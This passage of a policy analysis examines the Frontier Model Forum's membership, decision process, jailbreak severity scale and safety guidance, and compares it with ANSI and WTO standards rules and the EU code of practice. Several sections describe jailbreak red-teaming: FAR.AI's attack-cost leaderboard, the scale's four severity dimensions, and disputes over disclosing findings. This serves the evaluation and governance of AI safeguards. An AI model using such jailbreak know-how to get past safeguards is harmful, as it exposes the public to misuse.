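Even with a rule for expelling members, the companies might be reluctant to use it, because they would be judging a competitor for conduct they might later engage in themselves. US antitrust law can also treat the exclusion of a rival as an illegal boycott, so the Forum's lawyers would want written grounds and a fair hearing. Publishing those grounds in advance would make an expulsion easier to defend and the threat of expulsion more credible.

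### The case for and against a small membership

A small membership makes it much easier to exchange information confidentially. Six firms needed about a year to agree on what they could tell one another. Twenty would probably have needed longer, and every additional company that receives a working jailbreak makes a leak more likely. It is reasonable to require some record of responsible conduct before sharing such material.

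There is some evidence that the companies outside the Forum include ones that are weaker on safety. Whitehead (2026), in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, reported in December that leading models differed widely in how safely they behaved as agents, and that open-weight models did worst. Many leading open-weight developers are outside the Forum.

But membership is not a reliable sign of strong safeguards. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI, an AI Safety Fund grantee, measured how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak four leading models. It reported that the safeguards on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those on xAI's Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, from founding member Google, each broke for less than $300. Four models are too few to compare members with non-members. Still, the result fits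 the entry criteria, which test whether a company has documents and procedures, not whether its safeguards work.

Excluding careless developers also has a drawback. Warnings about new jailbreaks go to companies that already have safety procedures, but attackers can choose the model with the weakest defences. The Forum's plan to test sharing information with non-member developers would help with this.

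The case for a small group is much weaker for writing norms. xAI, for example, refers to the Forum's red-teaming protocols, adopting practices it had no vote on. It did so voluntarily and can stop. If a regulator made the same practices compulsory, xAI, Mistral and Cohere would have to follow rules that their larger rivals had drafted. This could cause harm even if the rivals acted in good faith. A company that runs its models on its own servers might sensibly recommend watching for users who attempt jailbreaks, but a developer that publishes its weights can't see what most of its users do.

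Admitting more developers would make the Forum fairer to the companies but would do little for users, academics and civil society groups, because xAI and Mistral share the current members' interest in cheap tests and quick releases. The people who would suffer from a biological attack or a failed power grid have the most reason to want stricter norms, and they cannot join. Bodies that write consensus standards commonly limit how many votes one interest can hold, but developers hold all the votes in the Forum. Pielemeier and colleagues argue that AI governance most urgently needs to be inclusive, and the Forum's entry rules do badly on inclusiveness.

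The Forum could keep its confidential channel small and still open up the rest of its work. A public brief on how to test a model contains no secrets, so outsiders could help write it and vote on it without seeing a jailbreak. At present they can only comment, and the Forum will review the comments on its jailbreak scale "in consultation with our members".

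## How does the Forum decide what counts as best practice?

The Forum has not published a procedure for writing or approving its documents. Its briefs, progress updates and annual report describe enough of the process to reconstruct how a document begins, but the Forum doesn't explain who settles disagreements, who approves the final text, or whether a single firm can block it.

### From workstream to publication

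The founders planned a charter, a working group and an executive board to lead the Frontier Model Forum's efforts, according to *Our purpose*, an early page on the Forum's website. In its current account of its governance, the Forum mentions the board but not the charter or the working group.

The Frontier Model Forum's work on best practice begins in its workstreams. By August 2024 it had set up internal standing groups for two of them, one of biosafety experts and one of people who lead cyber testing and threat modelling (working out who might attack and how). It had also brought together security experts from the member firms to work on protecting the models themselves. The Forum doesn't explain who picks the subject of a brief or whether an outsider can propose one, so a subject that all the firms want to avoid could be left out without anyone noticing.

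Outsiders seem to contribute more on some subjects than on others. On 20 December 2024 the Forum released two taxonomies of safety tests. For the one on biology, it consulted experts from its member firms and "a diverse group of external experts". The general one, *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, drew on published literature and safety experts from "across the Frontier Model Forum".

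Later documents follow a similar pattern. The Forum consulted the wider biosafety community for *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), and outside specialists in AI safety and biosecurity for *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026). In its February 2026 report on cyber risks, by contrast, the Forum cites only "expert discussions among FMF member firms". It still describes the report's thresholds as reflecting an emerging consensus "in the cybersecurity community", but a discussion among six companies can't establish that. The Forum may have consulted others without saying so, but readers can't tell whether it did.

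Even when the Forum mentions outsiders, it can be vague about their role. The Forum's *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, from July 2024, opened a series based on interviews and workshops with the firms' own experts, with outside input "where possible". A month later, the Forum described the series as drawing on internal and external workshops and interviews. It doesn't name the outsiders or say how many took part in either text, and there is no sign that any of them had a vote.

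The Forum's staff and the firms' experts probably do the drafting together. The 2024 brief has no named author, but in the Forum's November 2026 announcement of its scale for rating jailbreaks, Anthropic's head of public affairs, Sarah Heck, thanked "the FMF team" and the security experts at member companies "who put this together".

The Frontier Model Forum promises to publish material on frontier AI frameworks only "following careful review", but doesn't say who reviews it. The board may have to approve documents, since it oversees the organisation. Three of the five company officials who endorsed the jailbreak scale in the announcement (Larter, Crampton and Baker) were on the board in December 2025, so some directors very likely saw the scale before release. Their endorsements don't show that the board voted on it, though, and the Forum has published no voting rule, record of a vote or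 statement about vetoes.

The Forum also has no visible practice of recording dissent. If five firms wanted stricter wording and the sixth refused, the published text would look the same as if all six had agreed from the start. The February 2026 report comes closest to showing disagreement, because the Forum printed the members' own cyber thresholds side by side. Amazon's refers to helping a "moderately skilled" attacker, while Microsoft's includes several levels that refer to low-skilled ones. The comparison shows that the companies' policies differ, but not what each company argued for when they discussed a common position.

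### What standards bodies require

The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) is a private non-profit that accredits standards developers but doesn't write standards itself. Developers must follow its *Essential Requirements* before they can call a document an American National Standard. The rules cover who can take part, how a developer treats objections and how it counts votes.

The World Trade Organization (WTO) has a similar list for international standards, six principles that its committee on technical barriers to trade adopted in 2000. The principles have some legal weight because WTO members must generally base their technical regulations on relevant international standards, and the principles help decide which documents qualify as such standards.

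| Requirement | What it asks for | What the Forum does |
|---|---|---|
| Openness (ANSI and WTO) | People whom the standard directly affects can take part. Under ANSI's rules, their vote can't depend on joining an organisation. | Only companies that develop or deploy frontier models can join. It consults others when it chooses. |
| Lack of dominance (ANSI) | No interest or organisation can use its strength to shut out other views. | No one firm controls the board, but the firms together do. |
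| Balance (ANSI) | By long-standing criteria, no single interest holds more than a third of the votes on a safety standard. | Member firms hold all the company seats on the board. Outsiders have no known vote. |
| Consideration of objections (ANSI) | The developer answers written objections and shows voters the ones it couldn't resolve. | It invited comments on the jailbreak scale, without promising to answer them. |
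| Consensus vote (ANSI and WTO) | Under ANSI's rules, more than a simple majority agrees, though not necessarily everyone. | It often refers to "consensus" but publishes no definition or votes. |
| Appeals (ANSI) | Anyone whom the process treated unfairly has a realistic way to challenge it. | It has published no appeals procedure. |
| Transparency (WTO) | The body announces its work early and leaves time for comments. | It publishes finished documents and broad plans, and opened one recent document to comment. |
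| Impartiality (WTO) | The process doesn't favour particular suppliers, countries or regions. | Its member firms, all American, help write norms for their own industry. |
| Effectiveness and relevance (WTO) | Standards meet real needs and keep up with science. | This is probably its strongest point, since it publishes quickly and has access to the developers' experts. |
| Coherence (WTO) | The body avoids duplicating or contradicting other standards. | It builds on established cybersecurity methods and comments on US government drafts. |
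| Development dimension (WTO) | Developing countries get real help to take part. | It has published no arrangement for this. |

The Forum does badly on most of these tests, but it has never claimed to be an accredited standards body. A university or think tank can also publish advice without holding a ballot. The comparison matters because the Forum calls some of its positions a "consensus", by which it seems to mean that experts, mostly from the companies, have found common ground. A regulator could easily take the word in ANSI's sense, which is that the affected interests largely agree after hearing one another's objections.

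A WTO dispute over tuna shows how much the difference can matter. The United States restricted which tuna could carry a "dolphin-safe" label, and Mexico argued that the US should have used the definition from an international dolphin conservation agreement. In 2012 the WTO's Appellate Body refused to treat that definition as an international standard. The body behind it wasn't open enough, because new countries could join the agreement only if the existing parties agreed to invite them. The WTO's rule is about access for countries, not companies, but a government would struggle to defend a regulation by arguing that a Forum brief was an international standard.

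People can reasonably disagree about what a fair process requires. *Balance Requirements for Standards Development Organizations* (Baron, Contreras and Larouche, 2021) found that most technical standards bodies have adopted rules on openness, balance, consensus and appeals, but that "balance" has no generally accepted definition and practice varies, sometimes dramatically. Some successful specifications come from company-run groups, such as the one behind Bluetooth, which electronics firms control with few objections. But the case for giving outsiders a vote is much stronger when a norm concerns their safety. Customers can return headphones that won't connect, whereas AI-assisted sabotage of a water plant could harm nearby residents who never bought anything from an AI company.

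### Two antitrust cases

Baron and colleagues trace these procedural rules partly to antitrust law, along with trade law, public procurement and the customs of standards bodies. Two US Supreme Court cases explain the antitrust concern.

The first, *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), is about a safety device that cuts off a boiler's fuel when the water gets too low. The society, known as ASME, publishes a boiler code that requires the device, and many governments have written that code into law. McDonnell & Miller dominated the market for these cutoffs until a small rival, Hydrolevel, began winning business with a version that included a time delay.

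John James, a vice president of McDonnell & Miller, was also vice chairman of the ASME subcommittee responsible for that part of the code. He and his colleagues met the subcommittee's chairman, and James helped draft a question about time delays, which the company then sent to ASME. ASME's staff passed it to the chairman, who wrote the answer without consulting the rest of the subcommittee. The reply, on ASME's letterhead, implied that a cutoff with a delay was unsafe. McDonnell & Miller's sales staff showed it to customers as proof that Hydrolevel's product violated the code. Hydrolevel later went out of business.

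The Court held ASME liable by six votes to three, although the society had not approved the scheme and gained nothing from it. The men had acted with ASME's apparent authority, and the Court reasoned that the society was best placed to prevent people from abusing its reputation. The abuse occurred in interpreting the code, after ASME had written it. The Forum's jailbreak scale will also need interpretation, and if an employee of one member could rate a rival's jailbreak in the Forum's name, the Forum would be exposed to the same kind of claim. There is no sign that anyone has tried this, but a written rule on who can interpret the scale would make it harder.

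In *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head* (1988), companies manipulated a vote on an electrical code. Indian Head made plastic conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires inside buildings. It asked the National Fire Protection Association to permit plastic conduit in its model electrical code, which state and local governments routinely adopt as law. An expert panel approved the change, which then needed a majority at the association's 1980 annual meeting.

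Allied Tube, the largest American producer of steel conduit, agreed with other steel interests to pack the meeting, and together they recruited 230 people to join the association and vote no. Allied recruited 155 of them, including a sales director's wife and employees who had nothing to do with electrical products. The steel side spent more than $100,000 on fees and expenses, and its group leaders used walkie-talkies and hand signals to tell recruits how to vote. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. Indian Head appealed to the association's board, which found that the steel companies had got around the rules but not broken them.

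The steel companies argued that they were only trying to influence legislation, which antitrust law generally allows. The Supreme Court disagreed by seven votes to two, because the association was a private body whose voters included people with a financial interest in the result. The Court accepted that private safety standards can benefit the public, provided the procedures keep members' economic interests from biasing the standards.

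Both associations already had formal procedures, so having rules on paper isn't enough. The fire association was also far more open than the Forum, and the steel companies exploited that openness to pack a vote. Nobody could do that at the Forum, because new members have to meet the entry criteria. But a record of how a standard was decided helps a company challenge it. Indian Head could point to an expert panel's decision, a vote count and the outcome of an appeal, while a company with a complaint about a Forum brief would have much less to show a judge.

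Antitrust law is also limited in whom it protects. Hydrolevel and Indian Head sued because their rivals had kept them out of a market. If the Forum's members agreed on a test that was too easy, other developers might welcome it, and the people at risk would probably have no antitrust claim. Balanced voting deals with this problem better because it gives those people a say before anyone publishes the norm.

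### How a voting rule changes the result

Suppose six firms want to recommend how many days outside testers should have with a new model before its release. Each firm will accept any number up to its own limit and vote against anything longer:

- Firm A: 5 days
- Firm B: 10 days
- Firm C: 14 days
- Firm D: 20 days
- Firm E: 30 days
- Firm F: 40 days

If all six have to agree, the longest period they can adopt is 5 days, because Firm A rejects anything more. If four votes are enough, they can adopt 14 days, with the support of C, D, E and F.

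The unanimous result also tends to drift downward. If Firm A falls behind its competitors and cuts its limit to 2 days, the unanimous recommendation drops to 2 days at the next revision, while the majority's stays at 14. If Firm F becomes more cautious and raises its limit to 90 days, neither recommendation changes. A new member can lower the unanimous result but can't raise it.

A majority rule helps when one firm is the problem, but not when all the firms face the same pressure. If a race to release models led every firm to halve its limit, the majority's recommendation would fall from 14 days to 7.

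Balancing a panel changes who votes. A panel of 18 might include the original six firms, six business customers who would accept up to 20 days, and six independent safety experts who would accept up to 45. Under a two-thirds rule, a proposal would need 12 votes. A period of 20 days would get 15, from all the customers and experts and three of the firms. A longer period would lose the customers' votes and fail. The panel would therefore settle on 20 days, and the six firms would take part without controlling the outcome.

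These numbers are invented, and real negotiations are less mechanical. Firms can embarrass a holdout or trade one concession for another. They can also avoid the argument by recommending "sufficient time" instead of a specific number, which every firm can accept because each decides for itself what is sufficient.

Unanimity does have some advantages. A firm is more likely to follow a practice it has agreed to, and a veto protects a company whose business differs from the others', such as the only one that releases open weights. Under majority rule, such a company can be outvoted, which is how the steel companies won.

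Outsiders don't know which voting rule the Forum uses, or whether it votes at all. But the way it gathers material may push it towards the result a unanimity rule would produce. In *Early Best Practices*, the Forum set out to document practices "across the member firms". If it includes only what all of them already do, the firm with the least demanding practices limits what the Forum can include, even without objecting to anything.

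### The jailbreak rating scale

The Forum's jailbreak scale is the best available test of its process, because the Forum has opened it to public comment. Without a common scale, two companies can rate the same jailbreak differently and spend their time on a minor problem while a serious one waits. The scale covers jailbreaks that could help with cyberattacks and combines scores in four categories:

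- **Capability gain** is how much a jailbreak adds to what an attacker could already do.
- **Capability scope** is how wide a range of harmful tasks it unlocks.
- **Ease of deployment** is how little effort an attacker needs to put it to use.
- **Ease of discovery** is how easily an attacker could find or obtain it.

Outsiders have about six weeks to comment, until 21 December, which compares well with ANSI's comment periods of 30 to 60 days. The Frontier Model Forum also plans to check whether different assessors rate the same jailbreak similarly and whether those ratings match real differences in risk. These checks are a good way to catch errors that a committee might miss.

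This appears to be the Forum's first formal comment period on a document of its own. It didn't open one in *Early Best Practices* or in its May 2026 brief on incident reporting. Its list of publications and news up to July 2026 contains no consultation either.

The comment period is an improvement, but members still have more influence than everyone else. Member firms, whose models the scale will rate, will help review the feedback, and the Forum will include whatever it considers relevant. It has not promised to publish the comments, explain why it rejected any of them, or let commenters appeal.

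Some people outside that discussion have a lot at stake. In a jailbreak dispute, the researcher who found the problem often wants a higher rating than the company that has to fix it. Gleave leads FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many developers before release. He writes in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that, in FAR.AI's experience, the companies listen but dispute how severe a finding is, decide alone how quickly to update their safeguards, and don't guarantee that they will act. Under ANSI's rules, such researchers would have a strong claim to a vote on the scale.

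The scale also closely resembles earlier work by one member, Anthropic. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Anthropic published its own draft scale in early July 2026. The draft used four measures: capability gain, breadth of capability gain, ease of weaponisation and discoverability. These match the Forum's four categories almost exactly. The Forum doesn't mention Anthropic's draft in its announcement, but it very likely used the draft as a starting point, or both came out of the same discussions.

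There is nothing improper about this, since somebody has to write the first version and Anthropic had publicly asked for criticism of its draft. But design choices in a first version can favour some companies over others. Anthropic measured capability gain against the tools attackers already have. Its hypothetical example is a jailbreak that gets a model to find a well-known software flaw. The jailbreak counts as serious when no other tool can find the flaw and scores zero once every security scanner detects it, although the model has done the same thing in both cases.

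This is a sensible way to decide what to fix first. It also means that a jailbreak's severity rating can fall because a competitor has released a more capable model, even if the jailbroken model's developer has fixed nothing. A hospital with old, unpatched computers might want the scale to measure the total danger instead. If the Forum publishes its reasons for its choice of baseline, outsiders can judge whether it considered the hospital's interest or only the developers' workload.

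### Speed

The best reply to all this is that AI moves too quickly for a full standards process. An International Organization for Standardization (ISO) standard typically takes about three years to develop, so a committee that started in 2023, when GPT-4 was the leading model, might be finishing now. In his June 2026 testimony, Meserole warned that many public cyber benchmarks were becoming too easy to reveal differences between leading models, and said the Forum wanted "emerging norms" to keep pace with what models can do. The Forum also acknowledges the limits of some of its work, presenting its *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) as a snapshot of current practices in a fast-moving science.

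The Forum has good reason not to wait for ANSI accreditation before publishing anything, because developers need advice about new dangers within weeks or months. Provisional advice from people who know the systems is usually better than none. A slow process can also favour the largest companies, which can afford to send staff to meetings for years.

But most of the missing steps wouldn't take years. The Forum could list the people it consulted, state how many firms must approve a document, and let a firm or an outside expert add a short dissent. None of this would delay a brief by more than a few days. Publishing comments and replying to them takes longer, but the Forum has already allowed six weeks for comments on the jailbreak scale. For an urgent warning, it could publish first and take comments afterward.

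Guidance issued quickly also needs a review deadline. ISO has a faster type of document for urgent needs, the publicly available specification, which it must eventually turn into a full standard or withdraw. The Forum has no published rule of this kind. Five of the 18 briefs on its July 2026 list have "preliminary" in their titles. Four of those were at least a year old, and the list included no final version of any of them.

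## Do its documents ask members to do more than they already do?

The Forum's main documents mostly do not ask members to do more than they already do. They describe members' current practices and the reasons for them, and seldom state a minimum that any member could fail. A developer that has only begun to test for severe risks can learn much more from them than can a regulator who wants to know whether Google or OpenAI is doing enough.

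The Frontier Model Forum published its most important texts in 2025. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (April) is about testing whether a model has dangerous abilities, and *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* followed in May. *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (June) covers which risks a framework includes and when a developer treats them as unacceptable. *Frontier Mitigations* (June) covers safeguards, and *Third-Party Assessments* (August) covers testing by people outside the company.

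### What the documents recommend

| Document | Main advice | How firm it is | Testable criterion | Disagreement among members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability assessments | Compare a new model with older ones, test for abilities that would remove an obstacle to serious harm, or simulate much of a threat scenario | Mostly "may" and "typically"; other rigorous methods "may be equally valid" | None; it gives typical test times but no minimum | Says that methods and decision-making vary, without naming firms |
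| Biosafety thresholds | Look harder at a model that could significantly help non-experts create a biological threat | A few "shoulds", chiefly on using several kinds of evidence | Partial; it doesn't define "significantly" | Prints each firm's threshold |
| Risk taxonomy and thresholds | Cover weapons, cyberattacks and autonomous behaviour, with one threshold for extra scrutiny and another for release | A survey, with little direct advice | None | Compares the firms' baselines for measuring risk |
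| Mitigations | Combine several layers of safeguards and test them separately and together | Mostly "may"; one clear "should", on not relying only on filtering training data | None; there is no pass mark | Says that approaches differ, without a firm-by-firm comparison |
| Third-party assessments | Use outsiders to check the company's tests, run different ones or add expertise | "Where appropriate" | None | Says that members "often differ", but not how |

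The Forum often uses its firmest wording for people outside its member companies. In the August report, developers "may engage" outside assessors, who "must" stay independent of the development process, have experience with structured safety arguments, and show they can protect sensitive information before receiving any. In the biosafety brief, the only clear "must" for developers is to exercise their own judgement about how much extra risk to accept.

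Some of this caution is justified. A safeguard that suits a model on a company's own servers may be useless for one with published weights. A joint rule among competitors about when to release products could also draw antitrust scrutiny, although the Forum doesn't give this as a reason.

### The biosafety threshold

The biosafety brief comes closest to a common rule. The Frontier Model Forum found roughly the same threshold in all six members' frameworks. A model crosses it if it can significantly help people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat, compared with other available resources. Crossing it is a reason to consider further assessment or stronger safeguards, but doesn't require any particular measure. Because the Forum took the threshold from the members' own policies, no member had to change anything to accept it.

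The firms' thresholds, which the Forum prints in an appendix, differ in ways that could affect a decision. OpenAI counts anyone with a basic relevant technical background as a "novice", while Microsoft puts a person with a science or engineering education in a "medium-skilled" group, above the low-skilled one. Google DeepMind's threshold mentions a mass-casualty event, but OpenAI's requires only that the novice could create a known threat.

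The firms also measure a model's help against different baselines. OpenAI compares it with the tools available in 2021, Anthropic with the online resources of 2023, and Amazon with other publicly available research or tools. Suppose novices complete a harmless laboratory exercise 60% of the time with a new model's help. Without it, they succeed 20% of the time with the tools of 2021, 25% with the online resources of 2023, and 50% with everything available today, including older AI models. The new model adds 40 percentage points by OpenAI's baseline, 35 by Anthropic's and 10 by Amazon's. OpenAI and Anthropic might strengthen their safeguards and Amazon might not, although an attacker would get the same help from the model in each case.

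The Forum acknowledges that the vagueness of "significant" makes companies harder to compare, that the right baseline is an open question, and that nobody yet knows exactly what combination of evidence shows that a model has crossed the threshold. Its most useful advice is to rely on several kinds of evidence instead of a single test. An outsider could check whether a company does this by reading its safety report, though a company that ran two weak tests would also comply.

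### Description and floor

A description of current practice succeeds if it is accurate, while a floor, which is a minimum that a company can fail to meet, succeeds if meeting it makes people safe enough. The same sentence can serve as either. "Developers test a model for a week before release" describes current practice, but it becomes a floor once an inspector starts to fault companies that test for six days.

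The Frontier Model Forum calls its capability report a snapshot of current practices. It repeats this description on its homepage, where it also lists an aim to "establish best practices". A regulator could easily treat the snapshot as the benchmark for a responsible developer, with some bad results.

First, the benchmark could show that one company was behind the others, but not that all of them were doing too little. In the report, the Forum says detailed tests of a model near a threshold can take a few days to a couple of weeks. A company that allowed three days would fall within that range and pass, although the Forum has offered no evidence that three days are enough.

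Practices that the Forum describes as optional would also stay optional, even when it makes a good case for them. One is preregistration, in which a team writes down its methods and scoring rules before running a test. The Forum explains that this can stop people from searching for a convenient result or changing the criteria afterward. It adds that "some developers may also at times choose" to preregister, and that doing so is sometimes undesirable because teams often discover flaws in a test only while running it. Medical researchers have the same problem, but leading journals have required advance registration of clinical trials since 2005, and researchers who have to change the plan can record what they changed and why.

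Snapshots of common practice also go out of date quickly. In April 2025, the Forum listed SWE-bench among the tests commonly used to assess how well a model can work autonomously. By early 2026, the leading models' scores on one version of it were too close to tell the models apart. A company that still relied on this test would be following the snapshot but would learn little about its newest model. The Forum expected this problem and said that developers typically replace tests that no longer distinguish between models. But a regulator who had copied the list into a rule would have to amend the rule.

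Current practice can also become an argument against asking companies to do more. *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, a comment in the German parliament's lobbying register, concerns an early version of the EU's code of practice for AI developers. The draft would have required companies to give outside evaluators sufficient time, engineering support and "non-restrictive" access to models on request. The comment objected that this went "far beyond the still-evolving norms" of giving selected assessors access under strict conditions. Security is a fair reason to restrict access, but the norm alone is not, because it shows only that companies don't yet do what the draft would have required. A Forum report that records the norm makes this kind of objection look stronger.

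### Outside assessment in the EU's code

The European Commission published the final version of its *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* on 10 July 2025, less than four weeks before the Forum's report on third-party assessments. The code has a safety and security chapter for developers whose models could pose large-scale risks. The code is voluntary, but CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the chapter as "a minimum standard of practice". Five of the Forum's six members signed the code, and Meta, the sixth, refused.

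AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* quotes the central promise, that signatories "will ensure" that qualified independent evaluators, in addition to company staff, test their models. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarises the exemptions and the access that companies must provide.

| Question | The Forum's report | The EU's code |
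|---|---|---|
| Does a developer need outside assessment? | "Where appropriate" | Yes, unless an exemption applies |
| When can it go without? | Whenever it judges that outsiders wouldn't add enough | If the model is already proven comparably safe, or if reasonable efforts to find an evaluator fail |
| Who can do the work? | Outsiders with the right expertise and security; for some tests, also "sufficiently independent" employees | Independent external evaluators with relevant expertise and strict security |
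| What do they get to see? | The minimum information necessary; a version with limited safety training "may potentially be helpful" | Adequate access, which can include the model's internal calculations, its written reasoning and a version with the fewest safeguards |
| What does the public learn? | The Forum sets no requirement | A summary of the risk assessment and safeguards |

Suppose a developer's own tests put a new model just below the threshold for doing AI research autonomously. The Frontier Model Forum uses almost the same example in its report, and says that having outsiders repeat those tests "becomes helpful for confirmation". The developer could agree, skip the outside tests for lack of time before the release, and still be consistent with the report. The EU's code would require it to bring in an outside evaluator or rely on one of the two exemptions, and a regulator could ask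 which one.

The Forum also defines third-party assessment loosely. It counts open-ended tests, in which the assessors choose their own methods, and says that a company's own employees can do some of this testing if they are independent enough of the teams running its main tests.

The EU's code also has gaps. It doesn't settle in practice how much access is "adequate". Few organisations can do this kind of testing, as the Forum points out, so companies may often be able to claim that they looked for an evaluator and found none. interface, a Berlin think tank, recommended a tighter rule that would exempt companies only if they searched for four weeks and found no qualified assessor. Even so, the code requires companies to explain a missing assessment.

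### The case for describing first

The Forum replies that shared description has to come before standards. In the August report, it says that the document mainly describes what members do or have considered, and that no standards exist yet for it to prescribe. That statement is defensible even though the EU's code already existed, because the code sets out duties without a detailed technical method for carrying them out. Assessors design their tests differently, which makes the results hard to compare. If a standards body set a pass mark too early, a company could do well on a test that measured the wrong thing.

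A second part of the reply is that six companies would be overstepping if they decided among themselves how much risk is acceptable. In its June report on thresholds, the Frontier Model Forum says that the final decision requires public discussion and input from many groups.

Outside researchers agree that the science is immature. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a technical report from the research organisation GovAI, finds no agreed way to judge whether these safeguards work or to compare them across models. It makes seven recommendations towards a common standard.

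The Forum's reply is therefore strong on pass marks for dangerous abilities, but weaker on rules that need no new measurement. It could already recommend, as provisional minimums, that the people who test a model shouldn't report to the people who want to release it, and that a developer near a threshold should ask an outsider to repeat its tests. The public could still decide how much risk is acceptable.

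On 29 July 2026 FAR.AI, an outside group, published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards, which it describes in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*. The standard lists types of attack that a frontier model should withstand using only defences that other developers already run in their products. No company can object that a requirement is technically impossible, since at least one competitor has met it.

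FAR.AI ran several hundred thousand prompts on four models under the same conditions. It counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a given area, such as chemical or cyber threats, and then estimated what an attacker would have to spend to find one. It found no universal jailbreaks for the models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and estimated the likely cost of finding one at more than $14,000, compared with less than $300 for Google's. FAR.AI traced every weakness it found to a known class of attack that already has a defence.

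In its report on mitigations, the Frontier Model Forum describes the range of safeguards that its members use or are researching, and says that not all of them suit every model. FAR.AI also starts from what companies already do, but it expects other companies to match defences that work at one. Google could have acted consistently with everything in the Forum's report and still had the weaknesses that FAR.AI found. Google has since released newer models, so FAR.AI's findings may not describe its current safeguards.

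The Minimal Standard has limits too. It can't require a defence that no company has built, and it covers only safeguards against misuse, not how to set thresholds or when to delay a release. FAR.AI warns that passing doesn't certify a model as secure, and that its cost estimates assume an attacker with its own tools. FAR.AI also both wrote the standard and ran the tests, and it has received money from the AI Safety Fund, which the Forum manages. Even so, it published a result that embarrassed one of the Forum's founders.

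### Do members follow the documents?

Members can hardly violate advice this loose, but some of the Forum's descriptions are specific enough to compare with company practice. The best recent evidence is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven AI researchers and governance experts graded nine companies on evidence up to 3 June 2026. The grades are open to argument because the institute wants stricter controls on AI and some of the panel are well-known critics of the industry. The company policy changes the index reports are easier to verify.

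At least one member seems to fall short of what the Forum calls typical. In the capability report, the Frontier Model Forum says that designated decision-makers typically have clear accountability and enough authority to decide whether a release goes ahead. The Future of Life Institute reports that it is still unclear which body inside Google DeepMind can halt a deployment independently of executive leadership. It also recommends that OpenAI remove its leaders' power to override the company's Safety Advisory Group. The Forum's description is compatible with that power because it doesn't require the people who assess a model to make the final decision.

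The most serious finding in the index is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally if they approached their own danger limits, with some citing conditions that depend on competitors. Anthropic made its change in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its frontier AI framework. The index recommends that Anthropic reverse the change.

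A year earlier, the Frontier Model Forum had set out the members' conditions about competitors side by side:

- **OpenAI** could adjust its safeguards if a rival had released a similar system without comparable protection. It had to confirm that this wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, and stay more protective than the rival.
- **Google** said that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones.
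- **Anthropic** could reconsider its required safeguards if another developer was about to pass a threshold without equivalent measures. It promised to remain more cautious than that developer and to press for regulation.

Each condition makes some sense for a single company, because a careful developer that stops alone may only lose customers to a careless one. But if every firm judges its model against what its rivals have already released, the total risk can keep rising. Suppose the yearly chance of a serious AI-assisted attack starts at 1%, and each firm accepts a release that adds no more than 0.3 percentage points. Four firms then release models that each add 0.2 points. Every model passes when compared with the risk just before its release, and the chance rises to 1.8%. If the firms had kept the original 1% as the baseline, the second model would have failed, because the first two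 together add 0.4 points.

The Forum calls this "risk creep" and treats the choice of baseline as an open question. It suggests that developers could commit to standards as strict as the industry's current baseline, and share enough information for others to see what that baseline is. This would stop one firm from falling behind the rest, but all of them could still loosen their standards together.

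The Forum's June 2025 report described the companies' policies without advising them to keep any particular promise, so weakening a pledge to pause did not breach it. Had the Forum set a minimum standard, it could have said that a member had fallen below it.

Some members also do more than the Forum's documents ask, or have promised to. The index ranks OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly because it works with a variety of outside testers, and notes that Anthropic has committed to third-party audits. The documents ask for such outside checks only "where appropriate."

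The index doesn't cover Amazon or Microsoft. The Forum could fill that gap more easily than most outsiders because all six firms already discuss their practices with it. However, it doesn't appear to have published any review of how closely they follow its advice.

### What the Forum has added

In its annual report, the Frontier Model Forum says it played "a key role in pioneering frontier AI frameworks". This is generous, since by the Forum's own account in June 2025, these frameworks first appeared in late 2023, when Anthropic and OpenAI published theirs and METR, a research organisation that tests models, published an introduction to the idea. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025), which compares the companies' frameworks with international risk-management standards, credits the frameworks with concrete mechanisms such as capability thresholds and set triggers for testing. The Forum's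 main contribution was to explain these mechanisms and make them easier to compare. Its lists of the members' thresholds and conditions save outsiders from searching six policies, and they include details unflattering to the firms.

The Frontier Model Forum has also made some proposals that go beyond describing what its members already do. Its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, from March 2025, divides the results of biological safety tests into those developers should publish, those they should share only with trusted experts, and those they should keep private. A shared rule is valuable because publishing too little prevents outsiders from checking a company's claims, while publishing too much could help an attacker. But the tiers reflect the thinking of the member firms, which also have commercial reasons to keep embarrassing results private. The scheme would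 be easier to trust if an independent expert could see the results in the private tier.

The Forum has also pointed out what members' own tests can miss. In April 2025 it warned that developers typically test one model at a time, and so may overlook risks that arise when someone combines several. In July 2026 it applied a similar argument to AI agents and specialised biological tools, which together may have abilities that don't show up when a developer tests each separately. That brief identifies "preliminary areas of concern", so it doesn't set a new testing requirement, but it gives members a reason to change what they test. The information-sharing agreement and the scale for rating jailbreaks are also new joint work, not just records of what each firm did before.

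Companies outside the Forum might have to change the most to follow its documents. The Future of Life Institute advises Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai to publish a full safety framework, which every Forum member already has. Mistral would need one to follow the Forum's reports. A document that requires nothing new of Anthropic could therefore still improve safety at other companies, as long as nobody treats it as evidence that Anthropic is doing enough.

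## Does industry money bias what a body recommends?

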